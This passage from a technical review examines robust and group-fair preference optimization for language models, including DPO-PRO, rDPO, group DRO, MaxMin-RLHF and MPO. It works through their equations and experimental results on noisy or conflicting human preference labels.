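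On a task of detecting toxic online comments, ordinary training had an average accuracy of 92.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 64.6%. CVaR training lowered both, to 89.1% and 63.9%. CVaR with the DORO filter reached 90.5% and 68.0%. On photographs of faces, the filter raised CVaR's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2%. These experiments tested classifiers, not language models trained on preferences. The researchers also used group labels to select the final models, which makes the results look better than they would be without those labels.

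Worst-group accuracy is sensitive to $\epsilon$, the fraction of data the filter drops. On the photographs, it peaked when the filter dropped 0.5% of the data and fell when it dropped much more. The smallest group made up about 0.8% of that dataset, so the runs that dropped 1% could in principle have discarded the whole group. Zhai and colleagues prove an upper bound on worst-group loss, but it gives limited reassurance because, with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, it is never below three times the limit they assume on the root-mean-square loss. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the algorithm has no proof of convergence and can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data.

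The loss alone cannot distinguish a mistaken label from an unusual but sincere preference, but additional labels can help. If five more people look at a high-loss pair and all disagree with the recorded choice, the label was probably an error, but if two of them agree with it, the disagreement probably reflects a real difference in preference. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that robust DPO should put its uncertainty mainly in the labels. Developers control how they collect prompts and responses, and collecting more data reduces the uncertainty there, but it is unlikely to settle what people prefer when their judgements are noisy.

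## Sets that change only the preference labels

A narrower set keeps every prompt and response fixed and lets the opponent change only the probability that people prefer one response to the other. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* uses this set in a method called DPO-PRO. One argument for the narrower set is that an opponent who can reweight whole pairs may concentrate on prompts that hardly anyone sends, so the model improves on those and gets worse on ordinary ones. The other is that labels stay noisy, while developers control the rest of the data. The same person may judge a pair differently on another day, and a language model that stands in for human labellers makes its own errors.

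A set of label probabilities is most useful against biased labels. It is less useful against disagreement among labellers, which doesn't vanish with more data but can be measured. If 1,000 people compare two responses and 60% choose the first, the true share among people like them is probably within 3 points of 60%. Someone still has to decide how to treat the other 40%, but the size of that group is roughly known. More labels of the same kind cannot correct the bias that arises when labellers differ from the eventual users, or when an automated judge always favours long answers. The set offers no protection against unfamiliar prompts.

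### A penalty on the margin

Let $q$ be the estimated probability that people prefer the first response, and let $m$ be the policy's margin in favour of that response. The expected DPO loss on the pair is

$$L_q(m)=-q\log\sigma(m)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-m)=-\log\sigma(m)+(1-q)\,m,$$

where the second form uses the identity $\log\sigma(m)-\log\sigma(-m)=m$. Lowering $q$ by $r$ adds $rm$ to the loss, and raising it by $r$ subtracts $rm$. The opponent therefore lowers $q$ when the margin is positive and raises it when the margin is negative:

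$$\max_{|p-q|\le r}L_p(m)=L_q(m)+r\,|m|.$$

This holds as long as $q-r$ and $q+r$ both lie between 0 and 1. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) derives the same penalty for online training, in which the policy generates the pairs it learns from.

If the policy can give each pair its own margin, ordinary training makes the predicted probability $\sigma(m)$ equal to the observed share $q$. The penalty moves that probability towards one half by $r$, but never past one half. With $r=0.1$, the margins change as follows.

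| Share preferring the first response | Ordinary margin | Robust margin | Proportion kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| 65% | 0.62 | 0.20 | 32% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.85 | 61% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.39 | 63% |

A set that changes only the labels shrinks every margin, and near-ties lose the largest proportion. It erases any split closer than 60/40, so the policy keeps the reference policy's relative odds for the two responses. A KL set over whole pairs shrinks all margins by the same factor, which a developer can imitate by raising $\beta$. No single value of $\beta$ would erase a 55/45 split and keep three fifths of the margin on an 80/20 split.

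Most datasets have one hard label per pair, so $q=1$ and the opponent can only lower it. When the margin is positive, the robust loss is $(1-r)$ times the loss on the recorded label plus $r$ times the loss on the opposite label. This is label smoothing, which trains the model as if a share $r$ of the labels were wrong. When the margin is negative, the recorded label is already the worst case, so the loss does not change.

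A mislabelled pair therefore keeps its full influence, while correctly ordered pairs lose some of theirs. In the earlier example of four pairs with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0, setting $r=0.1$ raises the mislabelled last pair's share of the gradient from 47% to 57%. That is much less than the 95% it gets from the KL weights, but the change is still in the wrong direction.

If $r$ is large enough to cover every observed majority, the best policy has a margin of zero on every pair. Li and colleagues came close to this result in an experiment with a small policy that chose among 12 fixed responses to each prompt. The training labels leaned by up to 7.5 percentage points towards stylistic features that conflicted with true quality. Robust training cut the average absolute margin, before multiplication by $\beta$, from 0.49 to 0.0025, and lowered the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932.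 A policy identical to the reference has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.6931, whatever the labels are, so the robust policy achieved its lower worst-case loss by learning almost nothing. The policy from ordinary training had also learned little, with a loss of 0.6923 under the true preferences.

### DPO-PRO

DPO-PRO lets the size of the possible change depend on $q$. Its set contains every probability $p$ with

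$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho,$$

which is a chi-squared distance without the factor of one half. The worst probability has a closed form:

$$\hat p=\begin{cases}\max\{0,\;q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\} & \text{if } m>0,\\[2pt] \min\{1,\;q+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\} & \text{if } m\le 0.\end{cases}$$

Training needs no inner solver and takes about as much compute as DPO. At $\rho=0.1$, the probability can move by 16 percentage points from 50%, 9 from 90% and 3 from 99%. The best margin is zero whenever $|q-\tfrac12|\le\tfrac12\sqrt{\rho/(1+\rho)}$, so at this radius the method treats every split closer than 65/35 as a tie.

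The square root also relates the radius to the number of votes per pair. When $n$ people vote on a pair, the standard error of the observed share is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, so a radius of $1/n$ lets the probability move by one standard error. A radius of 0.1 would suit about ten votes per pair.

With a hard label, $q$ is 0 or 1, so $q(1-q)=0$ and DPO-PRO reduces to ordinary DPO. Its protection requires soft labels, which developers can get by averaging several votes, querying an automated judge repeatedly or converting reward-model scores into probabilities. A single hurried click gets no more protection than three unanimous votes, because both count as certain. The researchers suggest replacing a hard label of 1 with $1-\epsilon$ where developers still want protection.

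In the main experiment, the researchers trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on the UltraFeedback preference dataset. They took the true preference probabilities from a reward model and simulated noise by mixing each probability $q$ with its opposite, $1-q$. At 30% noise, the training probability was $0.7q+0.3(1-q)$. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the trained model's response beat the dataset's preferred response, according to the reward model and to GPT-4o-mini.

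| Method | Reward model, no noise | 30% noise | 60% noise | GPT-4o-mini, no noise | 30% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.03$ | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

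The researchers say DPO-PRO leads on the reward-model measures at every noise level, but at 30% noise both rivals beat all three versions of it. DPO-PRO leads on both measures only at 60% noise, where the mixing reverses every majority. At that level, all the training probabilities lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so DPO-PRO at $\rho=0.1$ treats them all as ties. In theory it should learn nothing from these labels, which is better than learning the opposite of what people want, but few developers will have a dataset in which most labels are reversed.

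*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) uses the same set in a second experiment, in which Llama 3 8B writes reward functions that decide which mothers in a health programme receive phone calls. Without noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With 30% noise, DPO won 45.0% and DPO-PRO won 63.9%. Worse labels should not raise a method's win rate by 29 points, so these results probably vary a lot from run to run.

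### When the share of wrong labels is known

Some methods replace the uncertainty set with a specific account of how the labels went wrong. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label was flipped at random with a known probability $\varepsilon$ below one half. They compare conservative DPO (cDPO), which is label smoothing, with their own method, rDPO. For a recorded label with margin $m$, the two losses are

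$$\ell_{\text{cDPO}}=-\log\sigma(m)+\varepsilon m,\qquad \ell_{\text{rDPO}}=-\log\sigma(m)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

Both methods respond to the same noise, but cDPO shrinks margins and rDPO enlarges them. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response and 20% of labels are flipped, so that 68% of the recorded labels favour it. Ordinary DPO reproduces the 68%, cDPO lowers it to 61%, and rDPO recovers the original 80%. Taking the worst case over the recorded share with $r=0.2$ would produce a tie. rDPO can undo the flips because it assumes that they were random and equally likely in both directions. A worst-case method assumes neither, so it has to guard against a true majority smaller than the recorded one.

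Under Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds, rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, or about 6 times as many at a flip rate of 30% and 25 times at 40%. The rDPO loss on a single hard label also has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the margin grows. The theory avoids this problem by limiting the size of the parameters.

In their test on film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, rDPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. DPO on the noisy labels reached 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. A newer comparison, in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026), is less favourable to rDPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and gave rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate. The table shows win rates in percent against DPO trained on clean labels,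 judged by a reward model.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

cDPO does worse than doing nothing at every flip rate. That counts against the margin penalty for random errors, because with hard labels the penalty is label smoothing on every pair the policy orders as recorded.

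PLC-DPO and RW-DPO correct individual pairs. RW-DPO, proposed by Luo and colleagues, gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. A pair with weight 1 counts with its label as recorded, a pair with weight ½ has no influence, and a pair with weight 0 counts with its label reversed. The weight falls when the policy strongly contradicts the label. PLC-DPO mixes each pair's loss with the loss on the reversed label, in proportions that depend on the margin.

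RW-DPO and PLC-DPO do not seem to beat ordinary DPO by finding flipped labels. Their win rates were nearly the same, even though between 26% and 51% of RW-DPO's total correction fell on flipped pairs and PLC-DPO's correction reached them no more often than chance. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped. A general effect on training, perhaps less overfitting, is a more likely cause.

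Luo and colleagues prove that no method can detect every flipped label from one label per pair if true margins stay bounded, however large the dataset. If a label is as likely to be flipped as not and the true margin is 2, even a test given that margin is wrong 12% of the time. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) avoids the detection problem by assuming a cap on the number of flipped labels and removing or downweighting the pairs whose reversal would change training most.

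### Rankings of several responses

Many datasets rank several responses to each prompt. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, extend the label set to rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, a generalization of Bradley–Terry. The model picks the top response from the whole list, then the next from those remaining, and so on, each time with probability proportional to $e^{g}$, where $g$ is the response's implied reward. The loss of a ranking $s$ is minus the log of its probability:

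$$\ell(s)=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{g_{s_i}}}{\sum_{j\ge i}e^{g_{s_j}}}.$$

The opponent may move a total variation distance of $\rho$ away from the recorded ranking $s^\star$, and puts all of that probability on the ranking with the highest loss:

$$\ell_{\text{rob}}=(1-\rho)\,\ell(s^\star)+\rho\,\max_s\ell(s).$$

Of the $K!$ possible rankings, the worst one lists the responses from the lowest current score to the highest. If a ranking places a response directly above a lower-scoring one, swapping the two changes only one denominator, the one for the choice among the second of the two and everything below it. That denominator now contains the higher score instead of the lower one, so the ranking becomes less probable and its loss rises. Repeating such swaps eventually puts the scores in ascending order.

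With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the descending ranking has a loss of 0.72 and the ascending one has a loss of 3.72. If the recorded ranking is the descending one, a radius of 0.05 raises its loss to 0.87. For ten responses, one sort replaces a search over 3.6 million rankings. The experiments used four responses, which have only 24 rankings, so sorting saves little computation there.

With two responses, the method reduces to the one-sided label smoothing derived above. With more than two, total variation is a questionable choice because it counts a complete reversal of the ranking as the same size of change as a swap between two nearly equal responses, although labellers are much more likely to make the swap by mistake.

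Wu, Qian and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback rankings with two kinds of simulated error. Near-tie errors swap the two neighbouring responses with the closest scores, and top-rank errors move a worse response to first place. The results below are Kendall's $\tau$ on clean test rankings for the 8-billion-parameter model. Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

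| Training labels | DPO | Ordinary listwise | Robust, $\rho=0.05$ | Robust, $\rho=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Near-tie errors in 40% | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Near-tie errors in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Top-rank errors in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Top-rank errors in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

In every row but the last, using the whole ranking matters more than robustness. The smaller radius lowers the score by 0.015 on clean labels and raises it by 0.005 to 0.008 under moderate errors, where an increase of 0.01 means that half a percentage point more pairs are in the right order. The gain is larger when every ranking has the wrong response on top, but the model then orders only 57% of pairs correctly. The smaller radius shows the same pattern on the 0.6-billion-parameter model, although ordinary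 DPO does best there on clean labels. At $\rho=0.10$, the robust method does worse than ordinary listwise training in seven of the eight noisy comparisons across the two models. The error rate is clearly not the best radius, since 0.05 works best even when every label contains an error.

In online training, a reward model ranked responses that the policy had just generated. When the policy generated four responses per prompt, GPT-4 preferred the trained 8B model's answer to the dataset's chosen answer on 23.8% of prompts without robustness, 28.9% with a radius of 0.05 and 25.8% with a radius of 0.10. Before online training, the figure was 24.6%. For the 0.6B model, the best radius was 0.02.

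### Preferences that no reward can explain

All of these methods derive preference probabilities from a score for each response. A score cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Robust Nash Alignment method of Ahmed and colleagues works directly with a table of pairwise probabilities $p_{ij}$ and looks for a policy that is hard to beat. For a single prompt, the objective is

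$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P}\;\Big\{P_p(\pi\succ\nu)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\},\qquad \mathcal P=\Big\{p:\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{KL}(p_{ij}\|\hat p_{ij})\le\rho\Big\}.$$

Here $P_p(\pi\succ\nu)$ is the probability that a response from $\pi$ beats one from a rival policy $\nu$. The adversary picks both the rival and the probabilities, and all pairs share one budget.

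The problem is hard because the adversary's two choices interact. For a fixed policy and table, the best rival has a closed form. Substituting it leaves a concave function of the probabilities to minimize over $\mathcal P$. Such a function can have many local minima on the boundary of the set, and finding the lowest is NP-hard in general.

The substitute problem replaces the fixed budget with a price $\gamma$ on divergence:

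$$F(\pi,\gamma,\nu,p)=J(\pi,\nu;p)+\gamma\Big(\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{KL}(p_{ij}\|\hat p_{ij})-\rho\Big),$$

where $J$ is the expression in braces above. The policy and the price maximize $F$, while the rival and the probabilities minimize it. In the exact problem the price can respond to the rival, but in the substitute it is set first. This can only lower the value, and it lets all four players update together by gradient steps.

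The gap between the two problems is at most $\rho\gamma_{\min}$ plus a small truncation error, where $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest multiplier allowed. The convergence proof requires $\gamma_{\min}\ge 1/(4\tau)$. With $\tau=0.05$ and $\rho=0.2$, which Ahmed and colleagues use in their smallest experiment, this bound is at least 1, the entire range of a win rate. The guarantee is therefore uninformative at these settings without a further assumption that removes the $\rho\gamma_{\min}$ term.

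That experiment used 60 artificial prompts with three responses each, arranged in a cycle with one narrow majority and two wide ones. Policies trained and tested at the same radius had a better worst-case value than the non-robust baseline, NashMD, on every prompt. The gains were 0.016, 0.031 and 0.049 at radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. But the policy trained at 0.4 did worse than NashMD on average when the real shift was 0.1 or less.

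The next test used 8,000 prompts from IMDb film reviews, with eight continuations for each. Three simulated groups of annotators preferred detailed, concise and hedged responses respectively, and the nominal model weighted the groups equally. Ahmed and colleagues sampled 600 other mixtures of the groups at each test radius and counted how often the robust policy beat NashMD. It won under at least 76.6% of the mixtures in all 25 combinations of training and test radius. The policy trained with the smallest radius, 0.01, did best, winning under 98.6% of mixtures near the nominal one and 84.4% at the largest test radius. The measure doesn't reflect the size of the lead, so a policy that people prefer 50.1% of the time under every mixture would score 100%.

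The last test used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. PairRM, a model that compares two responses directly, supplied the nominal preferences. Only 1.4% of response triples formed a cycle, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted the probabilities to within about 3 percentage points on average, so a reward would have represented these preferences with little error. Three language models not used in training then judged the summaries. The table gives the robust policy's win rate against NashMD on 1,000 prompts.

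| Training radius | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma-4 | Nemotron-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |

The robust policy wins five of the six comparisons, but no radius is best for every judge. The experiments do not verify the method's guarantees, which cover a finite list of responses per prompt and not free-form text. The robust method also trains a separate rival policy, whereas NashMD trains its policy against a blend of that policy and the reference policy. Some of the improvement on summarization could therefore come from a stronger opponent rather than from varying the preference probabilities.

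## Worst-group objectives when the groups are known

If a dataset records which group each labeller belongs to, the developer can let the opponent change only the mix of groups, while each group's prompts, responses and labels stay fixed. The structured method that Hu and colleagues tested on classifiers worked the same way, with categories of data instead of groups of people.

Let $P_1,\dots,P_K$ be the data distributions of $K$ groups, and let $L_g(\pi)$ be the policy's average loss on group $g$. The uncertainty set contains every mixture $\sum_g q_gP_g$. The expected loss under a mixture is $\sum_g q_gL_g(\pi)$, a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A mixture made up entirely of the worst-off group reaches that limit. Therefore

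$$\max_{q}\;\sum_{g=1}^K q_g\,L_g(\pi)=\max_{g}\,L_g(\pi).$$

Minimizing the worst-group loss is the same problem as DRO over all mixtures of the groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues call this group DRO in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) and use it to train image and text classifiers. The uncertainty set is very wide, because a group's share can rise from 1% of the training data to 100%.

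### Learning the group weights

Training directly on whichever group is currently worst tends to be unstable, because the worst group can change from one step to the next. Group DRO instead keeps a weight $\alpha_g$ for each group and adjusts the weights and the model together. In the version that Ramesh and colleagues use for GR-DPO, each step draws a pair at random from the pooled data, so group $g$ comes up with probability $N_g/N$, its share of the pairs. If the pair's loss is $\ell$, the algorithm updates the group's weight and then the model's parameters $\theta$:

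$$\alpha_g\leftarrow\alpha_g\exp\!\Big(\eta_\alpha\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\Big),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\alpha_g\nabla_\theta\ell.$$

Between the two updates, it rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The factor $N/N_g$ corrects for group size. A group with 5% of the data comes up in 5% of the steps, and each appearance counts 20 times as much. The model therefore moves along $\sum_g\alpha_g\nabla L_g$ on average, whatever the group sizes, although a small group's updates are rare and large.

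Because the updates are multiplicative, a group's weight grows exponentially with its accumulated loss. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have steady losses of 0.7 and 0.6, and $\eta_\alpha=0.01$. After 1,000 steps the first group has 73% of the weight, and after 5,000 it has more than 99%. Even a small gap in loss eventually gives the higher-loss group nearly all the weight, unless training closes the gap. In KLDPO, a small gap produces only a small difference in weight, because the KL weights depend only on current losses. The step size $\eta_\alpha$ controls how fast the weights change but doesn't limit how far they can move.

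For convex losses, both papers prove that the gap between the worst-group loss and its best possible value shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps. The bound in Sagawa and colleagues also grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups, so twice as many groups could require four times as many steps. The proofs apply to the parameters averaged over all steps, but GR-DPO returns those from the final step. The losses are convex if training changes only the last layer of a language model, but not if it changes the whole network.

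A simpler method is to give every group the same fixed weight. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with ordinary training and group DRO on CelebA, where the task is to tell hair colour from photographs of celebrities. Worst-group accuracy was 47.8% with ordinary training, 83.3% with equal weights and 88.9% with group DRO. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, equal weights did slightly worse than ordinary training (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal weights correct for a group's size but not for its difficulty. With convex losses, some fixed weights give the same model as group DRO, but finding them requires solving the robust problem first.

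### GR-DPO and the label in the prompt

GR-DPO adds the group's name or description to the prompt, so the policy can answer the same question differently for different groups. This removes most of the conflict between the groups. In the earlier example of two groups and three responses, a policy that knows the group gives each group its favourite response, and both groups get a value of 1 instead of 0.636.

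With unlimited data and capacity, a policy could minimize every group's loss separately, which would also minimize the largest loss. Ramesh and colleagues likewise prove that, for rewards, the ordinary optimal policy solves the worst-group version of the problem. The robust objective can therefore help only because real groups share limited parameters and data. The developer also has to know each user's group at deployment, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' classifiers need the group labels only during training.

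The first experiments used two synthetic groups with opposing preferences, 300 comparisons and a simple policy that chose among eight actions. Ramesh and colleagues varied the sizes of the groups, how easy their preferences were to learn, or both, and ran each case with 20 random seeds. GR-DPO had a lower worst-group loss than DPO in all three cases. Its advantage over weighting by inverse group size was smallest when the groups differed only in size. Such weighting corrects only for size, so it had no effect when the groups were equally large.

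The test on real opinions used Gemma-2B and GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer. The five groups were Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). The test replaced the DPO loss with the identity preference optimization (IPO) loss, which pushes every pair towards a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. Over five seeds, the robust version had a lower worst-group loss, a higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller gap between the best and worst groups than ordinary IPO. The algorithm put more weight on groups 2 and 5. If the numbering follows the order above, these are Egypt and Japan, which both had far more data than India or China, so a shortage of data was not the reason. The model performed poorly on both groups from the start.

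The training pairs set each country's most common answer against another answer picked at random, so a country that splits 40/35/25 looks as unanimous as one that splits 95/3/2. The method equalized performance between countries, but it did not protect people who disagree with most of their country.

### MaxMin-RLHF and a single policy for everyone

Chakraborty and colleagues consider a harder case, where one policy serves everyone and has no information about the user's group. Their impossibility result explains why a single reward fails in this case. Suppose a minority with 10% of the data picks the first of two responses 20% of the time, and the majority picks it 80% of the time. A reward fitted to the pooled comparisons predicts 74%, which is off by 6 percentage points for the majority and 54 for the minority. With two groups, the error for group $u$ is $1-\eta_u$ times the distance between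 the groups' preferences, where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the data.

The proof converts this error in probabilities into a minimum error in the reward's parameters, and then into a minimum loss of value compared with the best policy for group $u$ alone. In the theorem, this last bound is proportional to $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. The proof sketch squares the reward error, which suggests that the bound should contain $\epsilon^2(1-\eta_u)^2$ instead, but either version rises with $\epsilon$ and falls as $\eta_u$ grows.

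Learning separate rewards corrects the first error but not the loss of value. A single policy can't be best for two groups that want different things, however well the developer knows their preferences. The worst-case objective only determines how the loss is divided between the groups.

MaxMin-RLHF first has to find the groups, which it does with a form of expectation-maximization. The developer fixes the number of groups, and each group has its own reward model. The algorithm assigns each labeller to the group whose model gives that labeller's choices the highest joint probability, then refits each model to its members' comparisons, and repeats the two steps. Evidence about which group a labeller belongs to builds up quickly. If one model gives each of a labeller's choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives each 0.4, a single comparison favours the first by less than 2 to 1, but ten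 comparisons favour it by about 270 to 1.

The policy step computes the average reward for each group, picks the lowest and runs an ordinary reinforcement learning update on that group's reward. Sagawa and colleagues replaced this kind of hard selection with weights that change gradually, for stability.

In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated the labellers, with 30 training users in each of two groups with different tastes. By the fourth round, the clustering had assigned every user to the correct group. The policy was Tulu2-7B, an open model. The table gives win rates in percent against the untrained model on 50 prompts, for three pairs of groups. The last four rows are for a single reward, trained on data with the stated ratio of group A users to group B users.

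| Method | Pair 1: A | Pair 1: B | Pair 2: A | Pair 2: B | Pair 3: A | Pair 3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 48.9 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

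Compared with the 10:1 single reward, MaxMin-RLHF gains 10 to 15 points for group B with no loss for group A. But the users behind its two reward models seem to have been evenly split, so the 1:1 row is the fairer comparison. Against that row, the gains for group B are 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points. With 50 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 7 points, so only the consistent direction of the results is meaningful evidence. The single-reward rows do clearly show that ordinary training serves a minority poorly. In a separate test, the single reward's accuracy on group B fell from 70% with equal groups to 42% at 10:1, which is worse than guessing.

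### Small groups and shared traits

MaxMin-RLHF learns a minority's reward only from that minority's data, which is usually scarce. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated an earlier MaxMin-RLHF experiment on film reviews with smaller and smaller minorities. The minority needed about 20% of the data, the share it had in the original experiment, before its results came close to the majority's. Below that share, the method still optimizes for the right group but uses a poor estimate of what its members want.

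SharedRep-RLHF assumes that the groups care about the same few traits in different proportions. It represents each group's reward parameters as $\theta_u=Bw_u$, where $B$ is a matrix that describes the traits and $w_u$ holds the group's weights on them. All the data help to estimate $B$, so the minority's own comparisons are mainly needed to estimate a few weights. Mukherjee and colleagues state an error bound that depends on the total number of comparisons, not on the number from the group itself. The bound can't hold for a group with no comparisons, because there would be no data to determine its $w_u$.

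They compared the two methods on film reviews, school mathematics problems and single-turn dialogue. For film reviews, the majority wanted short texts, and the minority wanted texts that were positive and, to a lesser extent, short. For mathematics, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred brief ones and the minority preferred a guided explanation. The table gives the minority's average score on these two tasks. A policy trained with the true rewards scored 0.808 on film reviews and 0.415 on mathematics.

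| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews: SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics: MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics: SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

On film reviews, sharing traits helps most when the minority is smallest. On mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF does better until the minority supplies about 10% of the data, after which MaxMin-RLHF overtakes it. This is plausible, since a group with enough data has less to gain from sharing and may lose something if its tastes don't fit the shared traits. But SharedRep-RLHF also gets worse as the minority's data increase, and MaxMin-RLHF does better at 1% than at 5%. Differences between training runs probably account for part of this. The reviews and the mathematics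 problems also had a shared trait built in. The main comparison scores only the minority, so it is unclear how much the majority loses.

Sagawa and colleagues use a simpler correction for small groups. They add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss before picking the group with the highest loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a tuned constant. They do this because a model tends to do worse on new examples than on its training examples, and the gap is usually larger for small groups. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the smallest group had 56 of 4,795 training images. The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points. When $C$ was too large, the small groups did better at the expense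 of the large ones.

### Rewards on different scales

As the earlier example with two groups showed, a worst case over rewards depends on where each reward's zero lies. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, solve this by fixing the level of each reward $r_k$ with

$$\tilde r_k(x,y)=r_k(x,y)-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r_k(x,y')/\beta}\big].$$

Adding a constant to $r_k$ now has no effect. The normalized reward equals $\beta\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\pi_k$ is the policy that ordinary training would produce for group $k$ alone. Substituting this into the worst-case objective gives, for each group,

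$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r_k]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k).$$

Mixing preference optimization (MPO) minimizes the trained policy's largest divergence from any group's own policy. Each group's own policy scores zero for that group, so the objective measures a form of regret, or how far a group falls short of what it could have had.

The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the separate policies:

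$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\prod_k\pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k}.$$

The weighted geometric mean of the policies favours responses that are reasonably likely under every policy. With two policies and equal weights, a response that has probability 0.5 under one and 0.001 under the other gets 0.022 before rescaling, while a response with probability 0.2 under both gets 0.2. The developer trains the separate policies first and then only needs to find the weights $\lambda_k$, which takes no further reinforcement learning. However, all the policies must stay in memory.

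In their larger experiment, Wang and colleagues treated helpfulness, harmlessness and humor as the groups. They trained Qwen 2.5-7B and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compare its responses with the reference model's. Reward Soups, an earlier method, combines the separate models with equal weights.

| KL penalty and method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=0.1$, Reward Soups | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 | 53.5 |
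| $\beta=0.1$, MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 | 50.7 |
| $\beta=0.1$, MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 | 51.2 |
| $\beta=0.5$, Reward Soups | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| $\beta=0.5$, MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 | 51.6 |
| $\beta=0.5$, MPO | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 | 55.0 |

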